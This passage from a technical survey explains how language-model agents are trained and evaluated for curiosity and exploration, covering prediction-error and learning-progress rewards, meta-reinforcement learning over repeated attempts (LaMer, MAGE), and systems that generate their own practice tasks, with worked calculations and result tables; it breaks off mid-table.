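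Developers can also train the model to choose more informative actions. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes two methods, CURIO and ECHO, that reward each turn of an interaction by how much it improves a belief about something hidden. Any method of choosing experiments can only distinguish between the hypotheses the model has. If the true rule isn't among them, the most informative experiment may be a test between two wrong rules.

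### Prediction error in a game without noise

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole loop around a language model without changing its weights. The environment is a text game with no set task. Water makes a seed grow, a grown plant feeds a small baby herbivore such as a pig, and two grown plants feed a large one such as an elephant.

The system has three parts. The Statistician is a language model that reads the current state, an action and a list of hypotheses, and assigns a probability to the text describing what happened next. The Scientist, another copy of the same small model (Phi-3-mini), reads recent experience and proposes revised hypotheses, and an algorithm usually keeps a revision if it makes the observed results more probable. The Experimenter is a small neural network that plays the game. It is trained by reinforcement learning to produce results to which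 the Statistician assigns low probability, and the Scientist uses these results as new evidence.

Levy and colleagues compared rewards for prediction error and for learning progress. They scored each by how much the hypotheses improved the Statistician's predictions over the run, where 0 means no better than having no hypotheses and 1 means perfect prediction.

| What guided the collection of evidence | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
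|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Script matching the mix of events in the test | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Rewarding the Experimenter for learning progress did worse than choosing actions at random because the Statistician's predictions change only when the algorithm accepts new hypotheses. The acceptance rate fell from about 20% to about 2% during the run, so almost every reward was zero and the Experimenter drifted into random behaviour. Averaging progress over six hand-made types of event helped, but scores varied so much between runs that the advantage over random actions is uncertain.

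The game suited prediction error as a reward because its rules are fixed and it has nothing like a noisy TV. Complicated events also take longer sentences to describe, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the reward happened to lead the Experimenter towards the most instructive events. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to happen in more complex environments.

The approach also used a lot of experience. Each of the 400 rounds used 3,600 steps to train the Experimenter, although the Scientist saw only the last 150 of them. The resulting hypotheses were narrow, often just lists of examples. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, the hypotheses no longer helped predict any kind of growth. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the same experience kept some of its accuracy under the new wording, and ranked the correct result among its top three predictions in 67% of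 cases for large herbivores.

People decided that the system should predict the game's next message. In the prompts, they described the objects and said that they could be combined. They also gave the Experimenter a symbolic version of the game's state and defined the types of event.

### Changes in belief after an experiment

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a dataset and a budget of 500 hypotheses, but no research question. Agents built on the model propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and analyse the result. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after the model sees the result, and counts the answers.

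Suppose the method asks the model ten times before the experiment and ten times after, and the model answers "true" eight times before and once after. The method turns the first count into a probability distribution, Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. Adding the second count gives Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A finding counts as surprising only if the mean crosses 0.5, as it does here.

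A tree search uses these findings to decide which earlier hypothesis to extend. It favours branches that have produced many surprises and adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, like the one for rarely tried actions in the grid experiment by Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu. Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the search found 5–29% more surprises than the alternatives, including simpler tree searches, and did best on 17 of them. Annotators with science degrees were surprised by 67% of the findings the method selected, compared with 11% when the reward was the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising.

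Unlike the calculation with the boxes, this method measures what the model learned from an experiment only after running it. The search then relies on a guess that related experiments will also be surprising. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of a good finding, since the annotators rated the results about equally interesting and useful under all the rewards tested. When 500 hypotheses are tested on one dataset, some will look true by chance, and a chance pattern can change the model's beliefs as much as a real one. The model chooses its own questions within the datasets, budget and measure of success that people set.

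### Measuring progress without retraining

To measure learning progress, a developer needs the model's predictions before and after it learns from an observation, and retraining a model at every step is expensive. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether a model with frozen weights could do the learning in its context instead. In their method, the model predicts everything that came after an observation twice, once with the observation in its context and once with it masked. The reward is the improvement:

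r = Σ [log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history with this one masked)]

The method works when each result depends only on the action and on hidden facts that stay fixed, as with the boxes. On average, the reward then never exceeds the true information gain, and it gets closer to that gain as episodes get longer.

This reward can fail when results are partly random and also depend on the current state. Suppose a command sends the agent to one of two rooms at random. Seeing which room it is in helps the agent predict its next observation, even if it already knows every rule, and the reward wrongly counts this as learning. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every environment of this kind. The proof doesn't cover games whose results follow strictly from the rules and the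 starting layout. For an ideal learner in such a game, average prediction error equals information gain, which fits the success of prediction error in WorldLLM.

The experiments used three settings where each result depends only on the action and fixed facts. In Mastermind, for example, the agent guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. Rewards for prediction error and for learning progress both worked well. The researchers then added noise by choosing one colour in each episode and replacing it at random in every guess before scoring. With this noise, the policy trained on prediction error did worse than random guessing, while the policies trained on learning progress remained effective. The results were similar when the agent had to discover what potions do to stones.

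The predictor in these tests was a transformer trained on random play in the same family of environments, not a general language model. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general models often give poorly calibrated probabilities. People therefore still had to choose the family of environments and train a predictor on it, and they also defined what the agent was trying to find out.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

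*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) treats these systems as exceptions. It argues that current language-model agents explore stochastically, by varying their outputs and the contents of their context, instead of improving a model of the environment. The paper lists four requirements for a curious agent, proposes behavioural tests for them, and adds a fifth requirement for open-ended curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, proposed curiosity rewards for machines in 1991.

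| Requirement | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment responds to its actions, not what it will write itself | Score its predictions against the results |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions within the episode because of what it observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that didn't get the observations |
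| Act to learn | Choose actions by where it expects its predictions to improve | Offer actions of similar task value and see whether it prefers the informative one, and whether the preference disappears without the learning signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned when the context is gone | Clear the context, once keeping its stored state and once wiping it, and compare accuracy |
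| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to predict | None |

By these standards, the bonus for unusual text that Dai and colleagues tested isn't curiosity, because it concerns the model's own output. Reflexion stores an agent's reflections on its failures and Voyager stores skills as code, but neither scores predictions, so neither can choose actions by expected improvement. The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, works on problems that people define. Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example that meets the first four requirements. They judge AutoDiscovery closest to meeting the fifth, although its results stay in the search tree and don't update a model.

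One of the three replies they consider is that in-context learning already improves a model's predictions as evidence accumulates. They accept that this can meet the requirements to predict and to update, but object that task reward and the context, rather than expected learning, drive the agent's actions, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The objection about memory is sound for a model on its own, though a harness that saves notes can overcome this limit. The objection about actions is weaker, because a fixed function of the context can still choose informative experiments, as the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings did.

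Another reply is that agents with tools already interact with their environments. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction isn't enough if the agent ignores what it finds. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. This is good evidence that those models often fail to follow up unexpected information, although an agent might also leave a solution file alone because using it looks like cheating.

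Reinforcement learning does update the model's weights, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that the update comes between training episodes, too late to affect what the agent does next in the current one. They acknowledge that some training methods teach a model to learn within an episode, which makes the boundary less clear.

### A word or a difference in performance

Much of the disagreement is about what "curiosity" means. Amayuelas and colleagues define it by how a system works rather than how well it explores, and they ask only that people who use the term say which requirements a system meets. That seems reasonable, but their main claim, that current agents lack curiosity, goes further than their method allows. They themselves say that when the relevant computation happens inside a model, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. For example, we can't tell from GPT-6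 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 whether it chooses moves for what they will teach.

How well a method fits the definition also doesn't closely predict how well it performs. In WorldLLM, rewarding learning progress fits the requirement to act to learn better than rewarding prediction error does, but it gave worse results than random actions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error as a way to meet that requirement, although rewarding it in a noisy environment would make an agent press the lamp button forever. Their behavioural test would catch this failure, since the agent would not prefer the informative action.

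The requirement to act to learn still implies that agents which choose informative actions should need fewer actions. The shopping questions support this, as do the scripted explorers in *Theory of Space*, which needed fewer steps than the language models. Engländer and colleagues found that the prompt that made agents most likely to use the planted solutions also gave the best results on the original command-line tasks. But when they gave agents a file-editing tool, success on software tasks rose while the agents became less likely to open a solution they had found. On a familiar kind of task, a good routine can evidently help more than following up surprises. Amayuelas and colleagues' own tests would be the most direct way to find out how much each requirement matters, but they report no results from them.

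### Choosing what to predict

Amayuelas and colleagues call the choice of what to predict an open problem and have no test for it. This choice affects the results even when everything else works, as the examples of the lamps and the die show. A kitchen agent could try to predict where objects are, which commands work, or the exact wording of the next message. The wording is the easiest to score, but much of it may be noise. Rules about commands stay useful for longer than the locations of objects.

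For an agent with an assigned job, a person can often make this choice well, because the person can tell from the job which facts matter. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, and count an agent as curious if it experiments within a domain chosen by people. The problem is harder when nobody knows yet which facts will matter. An agent could estimate which predictions would help with the tasks it expects to face, but expected information gain does not measure how useful a prediction would be. It is 1 bit both for learning which half of the boxes holds the key and for learning which of two equally likely colours the inside of a drawer is painted.

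## Training over repeated attempts at the same task

Whether a fact was useful often becomes clear only on the next attempt. A developer can account for this in training by having the agent attempt a task, write notes on what happened, and attempt the same task again with the notes in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, training also credits the actions in the first. An agent that learned which half of the boxes holds the key will then tend to earn more reward than one that learned the colour of a drawer, so the developer doesn't have to define a novelty bonus or write a checklist.

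Training over repeated attempts at the same task is an application of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. The training has an inner loop, in which the model adapts to one task over several attempts, and an outer loop, in which reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the model adapts better across all the tasks. Researchers developed the idea in the 2010s with much smaller networks. A language model can run the inner loop in its context, so its weights can stay fixed after training.

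### Credit from one attempt to the next

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, turned this into a training method called LaMer. A trial has up to three episodes, all from the same initial state, and ends at the first success. After a failed episode, a prompt tells the model that it has not completed the task and asks it to identify its mistakes and write an improved plan. The plan and the record of the attempt go into the next episode's prompt.

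An action at step t of episode n receives the return

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γ^(m−n) · g(m, 0), summed over the later episodes m

where g(n, t) is the reward from step t to the end of episode n, g(m, 0) is the whole reward of a later episode m, and γ is a discount, which LaMer sets at 0.6 by default. Suppose that success pays 1 and that there is no discount inside an episode. If the agent searches the kitchen in vain and then succeeds on its second attempt, every action of the first attempt earns 0.6. If it succeeds only on the third attempt, the actions of the first earn 0.6² = 0.36. Ordinary training treats each attempt as a separate episode and gives them 0 in both cases.

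The cross-episode return can reverse the direction of an update. For example, if eight trials are run at the same game, two may succeed at once, three on the second attempt and three never. Under ordinary GRPO, a failed first attempt has an advantage of about −0.6, as in the knife game. With the cross-episode return, the mean for the eight first attempts is 0.475, and a failed attempt that led to success has an advantage of about +0.3, so training makes its actions more likely.

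A first attempt that repeated one useless command 50 times would also earn 0.6 if the second attempt happened to succeed. The method relies on averages, since informative attempts should lead to success more often than useless ones. Training also assigns the next episode's reward to the written plan, so the model learns to write plans that work.

Whether exploring first raises an agent's expected return depends partly on the discount applied to later success. Suppose an agent has three attempts, with a discount of 0.6 per attempt, and going straight for the goal succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt. Its expected return is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.125 ≈ 0.70. If it spent the first attempt only looking around, and this made the second certain to succeed, its return would be 0.6. Giving up the chance of success on the first attempt therefore lowers the expected return here,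 however much the agent learns. With a discount of 0.9, going straight for the goal returns 0.83 and exploring first returns 0.9. On harder tasks, exploring first can be better even with a discount of 0.6. If the direct approach succeeds 20% of the time, its expected return is 0.34, while using the first attempt to explore and thereby raising later success to 60% returns 0.45.

### LaMer's results

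Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several environments, including WebShop, a 6 by 6 Sokoban grid with two boxes and a 6 by 6 MineSweeper board with three hidden mines. For each task, LaMer ran eight trials of up to three episodes, while ordinary training ran 24 independent episodes, so both had the same maximum number of trajectories per update. Both used GiGPO, the strongest of the four ordinary methods the researchers tried. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent had solved after one, two and three attempts.

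| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. The paper's abstract assigns the last two figures to the wrong environments. Nearly all of the lead came from retries. Of the MineSweeper games each agent had failed at first, the ordinary agent solved 6% on its second attempt and LaMer's agent solved 40%. On WebShop the figures were 5% and 52%. The ordinary agent mostly failed in the same way again, which fits the finding that its trajectories varied least, the untrained model's varied most,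 and LaMer's were in between.

The table somewhat overstates LaMer's advantage, because the ordinary agent retried without any notes. When the researchers gave it the same records and reflections that LaMer uses, it solved 47.9% of Sokoban games, 60.4% of MineSweeper games and 74.0% of WebShop tasks within three attempts. LaMer then leads by 8, 14 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

What goes into the notes also matters. The next table gives LaMer's success within three attempts for three versions of the memory.

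| Carried to the next attempt | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Written reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Agents that carried forward only their reflections did best in every environment. On Sokoban, those that carried forward only the raw record did worse than ordinary agents with no notes. A discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, while MineSweeper benefited from a larger one, such as 0.9. That makes sense if early clicks on a MineSweeper board reveal a lot that the agent can use later.

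LaMer kept a smaller lead on harder versions of the games. It was ahead by 10 points on Sokoban with the most boxes and by 5 points on MineSweeper with the most mines. In ALFWorld, the researchers trained on four types of chore and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of the time at placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. The ALFWorld prompts list the currently allowed actions, so the agent had less to discover than one that must work out why a command fails.

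LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

### A re-run and a different reward

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison less favourable to LaMer. It used the same model and group sizes, but left on the model's built-in reasoning mode, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off while the agents played. By the final attempt, ordinary training with GiGPO had reached 71.9% on Sokoban and 79.7% on WebShop, against 68.8% and 70.3% for LaMer. LaMer was slightly ahead on ALFWorld, with 89.8% to 88.3%. The ordinary agent's Sokoban score was about 28 points higher than in the original paper. Longer reasoning may have made retries less valuable on a puzzle that the agent can solve by thinking ahead. But Yang and colleagues were testing LaMer as a rival to their own method, so their comparison isn't conclusive.

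Their method, MAGE, rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the task rewards of three attempts, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so without a discount only the last attempt counts, and failing earlier costs nothing. In practice they kept the discount of 0.6, which preserves some value for early success. MAGE reached 77.3% on Sokoban, 91.4% on ALFWorld and 100% on WebShop. When the team changed only the reward, replacing it with one like LaMer's, success on WebShop rose by just 0.8 points over the attempts.

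MAGE also trains agents to play games against varied opponents, where the agent must discover how its opponent plays. MAGE scored 67.2% at tic-tac-toe against a search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary training.

### Learning from many kinds of task

An agent can also learn to gather information within a single attempt. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks that require the agent to find something out, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and picking the best arm of a bandit. Their method, PAPRIKA, has Llama 3.1 8B play most tasks 20 times at a high temperature to get varied attempts. For each task, a program picks the success that took the fewest turns and pairs it with a randomly chosen worse attempt. The model first trains to imitate the better attempts, then trains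 on the pairs with a form of direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one.

Ranking attempts by speed rewards exploration. In twenty questions, an agent that asks whether the secret thing is alive learns more, on average, than one that guesses "apple", so it tends to finish sooner. Tajwar and colleagues use "curiosity" to mean gathering only the information a task requires.

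Training on about 22,500 trajectories raised the average success rate over the ten groups by 47% of its original value, with no noticeable loss on standard tests of general ability. To see whether the skill transfers, the researchers trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, leaving out each group in turn. Success rose from 42.25% to 62.25% on the bandit but improved only minimally on Mastermind. Like reinforcement learning, the method needs a starting model that sometimes plays well, and the tasks took a lot of human work to build.

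In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined varied tasks with repeated attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper, Hangman and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and Mastermind, which it had not trained on. Each trial gave the agent three attempts at the same task, and the reward was the number of successful attempts. The agent kept the full record of earlier attempts in its context and received no prompt to reflect on them.

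| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary training on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| Training over repeated attempts | 55% | 59% |

This is better evidence for a general ability to adapt than LaMer's tests, because the new games have different rules from the training games. Larger versions of the model improved most on later attempts, and the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2. Still, all seven games are short and require the agent to work out hidden information from clear feedback. The 32,768-token context also limited trials to three attempts.

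### Better exploration or better use of feedback

An agent can improve across attempts by gathering more information in the early ones or by making better use of what it gathered. The cross-episode return rewards both, and the results suggest that much of the gain comes from using the information better.

Sokoban is the clearest case. The whole board is visible and the prompt states the rules, so the agent has no hidden facts to find, yet LaMer improved by 13.5 points from its first attempt to its third. The agent must have been correcting its plans, or at least trying different ones. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Mastermind allowed only three guesses per attempt, so a player usually needed the clues from earlier attempts. Training over repeated attempts led to nearly three times as much success there as ordinary training. The two trained agents differed much less in exploration. After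 a failed first attempt, the agent trained over repeated attempts visited 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary agent and 1.64 for the untrained model.

Models that haven't had such training use feedback poorly. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) put a model's earlier attempts and their scores into its prompt. The model improved over successive attempts, but it improved almost as much when the scores were inverted, random or missing. On coding problems, seeing earlier attempts raised the share of answers that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%, and repeats of the worst attempt increased at least as much as repeats of the best. This tendency to copy may explain why raw records helped LaMer's agents less than reflections, which describe what to do differently instead of mainly showing the failure again.

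Training can separately improve an agent's ability to use feedback. *ReTTT* (2026) describes an agent that writes lessons during an episode and uses them to train a small add-on to its weights. Letting the add-on also change how the agent reflects raised success by 7.14 points. *Meta-TTL* (2026) leaves the acting model frozen and optimises only the instructions that guide changes between episodes. It outperformed the alternatives on text adventures and website tasks. One learned instruction reads "Select one primary experiment for the next episode", so learning to use feedback can lead to deliberate exploration.

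The best evidence that crediting early actions matters comes from question answering. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search Wikipedia, answer, reflect and try again. Its accuracy averaged 46.0% over seven question sets, compared with 43.5% for ordinary training. When they kept the repeated attempts but credited each one only for its own answer, accuracy fell to 43.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on passing credit from later answers back to earlier attempts, although that credit went to the reflections as well as the searches.

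LaMer's lower first-attempt scores on MineSweeper and WebShop appear to result from exploration, but they could also result from less practice. The LaMer agent trained on eight trials in place of 24 independent episodes, so it practised first attempts only a third as often. A direct test would give one agent's notes to another, as Ye and colleagues did with exploration summaries, and see whether the difference comes from the notes or from the agent reading them.

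Amayuelas and colleagues object that task reward drives an agent's actions. This objection is weaker over a whole trial, because an informative action earns task reward by making later success more likely.

### Restarts, checkable success and similar tasks

The method assumes that failed attempts do little harm. In WebShop, a failed first attempt usually means buying the wrong item. LaMer's agent failed on 32.2% of first attempts and the ordinary agent on 26.6%. A customer who pays for every purchase would prefer the ordinary agent, even though LaMer's agent is much better by the third try. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file can't start again from the same state. A developer could train the agent in a simulator that allows restarts, but there it would learn that early failures do little harm.

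Some tasks come up only once. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) therefore trains one model to write lessons from earlier mazes that help another model solve a new maze in a single attempt. This removes the need to repeat the same task, but only if the mazes have enough in common.

LaMer also requires a signal of success, because a trial stops at success and the reflection prompt states that the attempt failed. Many real tasks, such as writing a report, give no such signal. Xiao and colleagues need correct answers only during training. In use, their agent reflects and revises without being told whether its last answer was right, and only its final answer counts. They also tried giving the first two of four attempts no reward of their own, to encourage exploration. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set of questions that needed longer searches, but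 slightly lowered it on the seven other sets.

Finally, the training tasks must resemble the later ones closely enough for the same way of adapting to work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested this with agents that run commands in a terminal. Agents rewarded for trying new fixes after diagnosing a failure, and for checking and finishing their work, diagnosed or revised soon after 84.7% of failures, compared with 31.5% for agents rewarded only for success. However, success on unfamiliar tasks rose only from 37.86% to 38.80%. The agents had learned to respond to failure but had not become much better at finding its cause.

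## How agents choose goals and tasks to practise

All of these training methods need a supply of tasks, which people have usually written. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites five months of human effort for the data in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as making payments, playing music and keeping to-do lists. An agent could instead choose what to practise, which is exploration at the level of whole tasks. In the kitchen with the knife, it might decide to chill a tomato because it has never used the fridge.

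Systems that choose their own practice tasks share a loop. The agent, or a companion model, proposes a task, discards it if it is impossible or trivial, and otherwise attempts it, checks the result and learns from the attempt.

### Voyager's curriculum

The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, a building game with no set goal. Its prompt tells GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible. To choose each task, GPT-4 reads what the agent is carrying, what surrounds it and which tasks it has completed or failed, then proposes one that should not be too hard. It then writes a program to carry out the task and revises the program using the game's messages and errors. Another copy of GPT-4 decides whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the program goes into a library for later use. If the agent still fails after four rounds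 of revision, it asks for a different task.

The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random curriculum, the number of items fell by 93%, because some tasks are too hard until the agent has done others. A handwritten curriculum also did worse, because it could not respond to the agent's situation. Removing the check by the other copy of GPT-4 reduced the number of items by 73%.

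Much of this success came from what GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft, so it is weak evidence about environments that nobody has written about. Even in Minecraft, GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extended the system with visual information. Most of the other systems that followed derive tasks from what an agent has seen in the environment and use them to train a model's weights, which Voyager did not change.

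### Deriving tasks from exploration

An agent avoids the copper-sword mistake if it acts first and writes the task afterwards. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this on live websites with GPT-4o in four roles. A proposer looks at a site's home page, suggests a vague task, such as finding today's deals, and takes the first step. A refiner chooses each later action and rewrites the task to fit what the site offers, ending with a specific task such as buying a particular router at a 36% discount. A summariser then describes the whole attempt as one task, and a verifier judges whether the actions completed it.

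The system made 175,000 attempts, of which the verifier accepted 94,000, at a cost of $0.28 per accepted attempt. The researchers trained two small models to imitate about 30,000 of them and tested the models on 83 tasks on live websites. The success rate rose from 2.4% to 18.1% for Phi-3.5V and from 14.5% to 19.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, while GPT-4o scored 25.3%. GPT-4o did all the exploring, and the small models received its attempts as training data.

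In CuES, the model that learns also practises the tasks. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CuES*, describe five stages:

1. From a description of the environment, the system extracts a pool of concepts (the things it contains and the actions it allows) and writes principles for exploring it. Developers can add requirements or sample goals but don't have to.
2. An explorer model runs 500 sessions of up to 30 steps. At each step it sees the actions available, a few random concepts and a record of what earlier sessions tried in similar states, and it prefers actions that they didn't try.
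3. Another model reads 30 consecutive steps at a time and looks for stretches that achieve something. It turns each into a goal and a guideline, which is the sequence of actions that achieved it. It drops goals that it has low confidence in and goals that the system already has.
4. One model carries out each goal again with the help of the guideline, and another judges the result. Goals that fail are discarded.
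5. The system writes easier versions of the surviving goals by putting more and more of the guideline into the task text.

With the default settings, 62% of the goals proposed in AppWorld passed the fourth stage, compared with 17% in WebShop. After reinforcement learning on the generated tasks, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 14.3% to 45.2% on AppWorld, 23.7% to 64.1% on WebShop, and 31.5% to 44.2% on BFCL v3, a test of using tools over several turns. Mai and colleagues compared these scores with those of untrained models, including much larger ones. This comparison shows that the tasks are good training material, but not whether they are better or worse than tasks written by people.

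*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a related system from the same Alibaba lab, allows that comparison. It gives the explorer a profile of the environment that lists its objects, their properties and the operations on them. The explorer runs at a high temperature, exploring broadly for its first few steps and then following up what seems promising. Another model turns the record of this exploration into a task, following the developer's preferences. In the experiments, each task had to involve two kinds of object, three properties and three operations. The system also derives a reference solution from the record, replays it, and removes the task if the replay fails. During training, a language model judges each attempt against the reference solution.

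The table shows average success rates in percent after training on the benchmark's own tasks, on generated tasks, and on a mixture.

| Training tasks | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL v3, 7B | BFCL v3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 18.0 | 29.8 | 41.6 |
| Benchmark's own | 16.1 | 46.1 | 58.8 | 68.6 |
| Generated | 23.2 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Both | 21.8 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 73.0 |

Generated tasks did about as well as the benchmark's own on AppWorld and 8 to 10 points worse on BFCL v3. Mixing the two gave the best result in three of the four columns. Training on only 100 tasks brought one score to 40.3%, and increasing the number to 200 and then 500 gave smaller gains each time.

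Ye and colleagues object that CuES and Explorer put knowledge of particular environments into a model before anyone uses it, but don't teach the model to explore new environments. The transfer results in AgentEvolver partly support this objection. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on generated BFCL tasks scored 1.2% on AppWorld, no better than before training. However, training the 14-billion-parameter model on generated AppWorld tasks raised its BFCL v3 score to 56.0%, most of the way to the 60.3% it reached with BFCL tasks.

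### Why middling difficulty teaches most

A proposer can easily fill a training run with tasks that teach nothing. As the knife game showed, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward needs both successes and failures in a group. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, a group of eight contains both results with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight gives a signal |
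|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

Larger groups of attempts help with hard tasks but take more compute. At a success rate of 2%, an agent needs 35 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Liu and colleagues show that the necessary group size grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate.

Among groups of attempts that give a signal, those with a more even mix of successes and failures give a somewhat stronger one. If four of eight attempts succeed, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8, and if only one succeeds they add up to 5.3. Most of the benefit of medium difficulty therefore comes from getting a signal at all, which explains why many systems just remove the easiest and hardest tasks. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a system that discards questions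 the current model always or never answers correctly. *SCOPE* (2026), which scores answers against a rubric, keeps tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

The cut-off has two weaknesses. First, an agent may learn nothing from a task it completes half the time, for example if it must guess which of two lamps will light at random. This is a task-level version of the noisy-TV problem. Second, the system has to estimate the success rate from a few attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 2% on a task will fail all eight trial attempts 85% of the time, so the filter usually removes the task, even though it may be what the agent needs to learn. One way to keep such a task is to write easier versions of it, as CuES does, because hints can raise the success rate towards the middle. Another is to give credit for partial success.

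### Training the proposer too

In CuES and AgentEvolver, the model that proposes tasks stays the same while the learner improves. Explorer-Zero, which is unrelated to Explorer, trains the two in turn. The proposer starts in the same state the learner will start from. It explores, declares a task, and carries it out. Along the way it can mark subtasks, and the system saves the state of the environment at each one and at the end. The environment then resets, and the learner, called the solver, gets only the text of the task.

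The proposer's reward depends mainly on the share p̂ of solver attempts that succeed:

difficulty reward = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|

The proposer earns a reward of 1 if four of eight attempts succeed, 0.5 if two do, and 0 if none or all do. It also earns small bonuses for each subtask and for using different types of action or, in AppWorld, different apps.

The saved states let a failed solver earn partial credit. For example, a proposer might clean a knife and put it on a countertop, marking "hold a knife" and "clean it" as subtasks. If all eight solver attempts fail but three of them pick up a knife, those three get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0. Their advantages are then about 1.3 and −0.8. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages would be zero. In AppWorld, the share of attempts that earned no reward ended at about 22% with subtasks and 39% without.

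Training made the proposer better at building tasks, but apparently not at discovery. During training in AppWorld, the number of turns it spent exploring before declaring a task fell from about 14 to 7. Its tasks came to include more subtasks that depended on one another, but it did not use a wider range of apps or commands.

A proposer can also invent the environment. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes complete training environments as Python programs, each with a hint, and then learns to act in them. SPADE rewards the model for designing environments where the hint raises the agent's score, and the reward is the difference between the scores with and without it. If the agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts with the hint and three of eight without it, the difference is 0.5. Trivial and impossible environments both score 0 because the hint changes nothing. The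 random lamps would also score 0 if no hint could predict them. But an environment that asks for an unguessable password and gives it in the hint would score well and teach nothing general.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored on average 5.3 points higher than with the best training on fixed environments, across eight mathematics, science, code and reasoning benchmarks not used in training. SPADE's designer needed to draw on documents from a large text collection. Without outside material, a model that sets its own problems is limited to what it already knows and tends to reinforce its own errors.

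### Where the goals come from

People can write practice tasks, a system can derive them from what an explorer found, or a model can invent them from general knowledge. The table gives a rough comparison of the three using results from Explorer-Zero. It shows the percentage of test tasks solved by a 4-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld.

| Source of training tasks | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
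|---|---|---|
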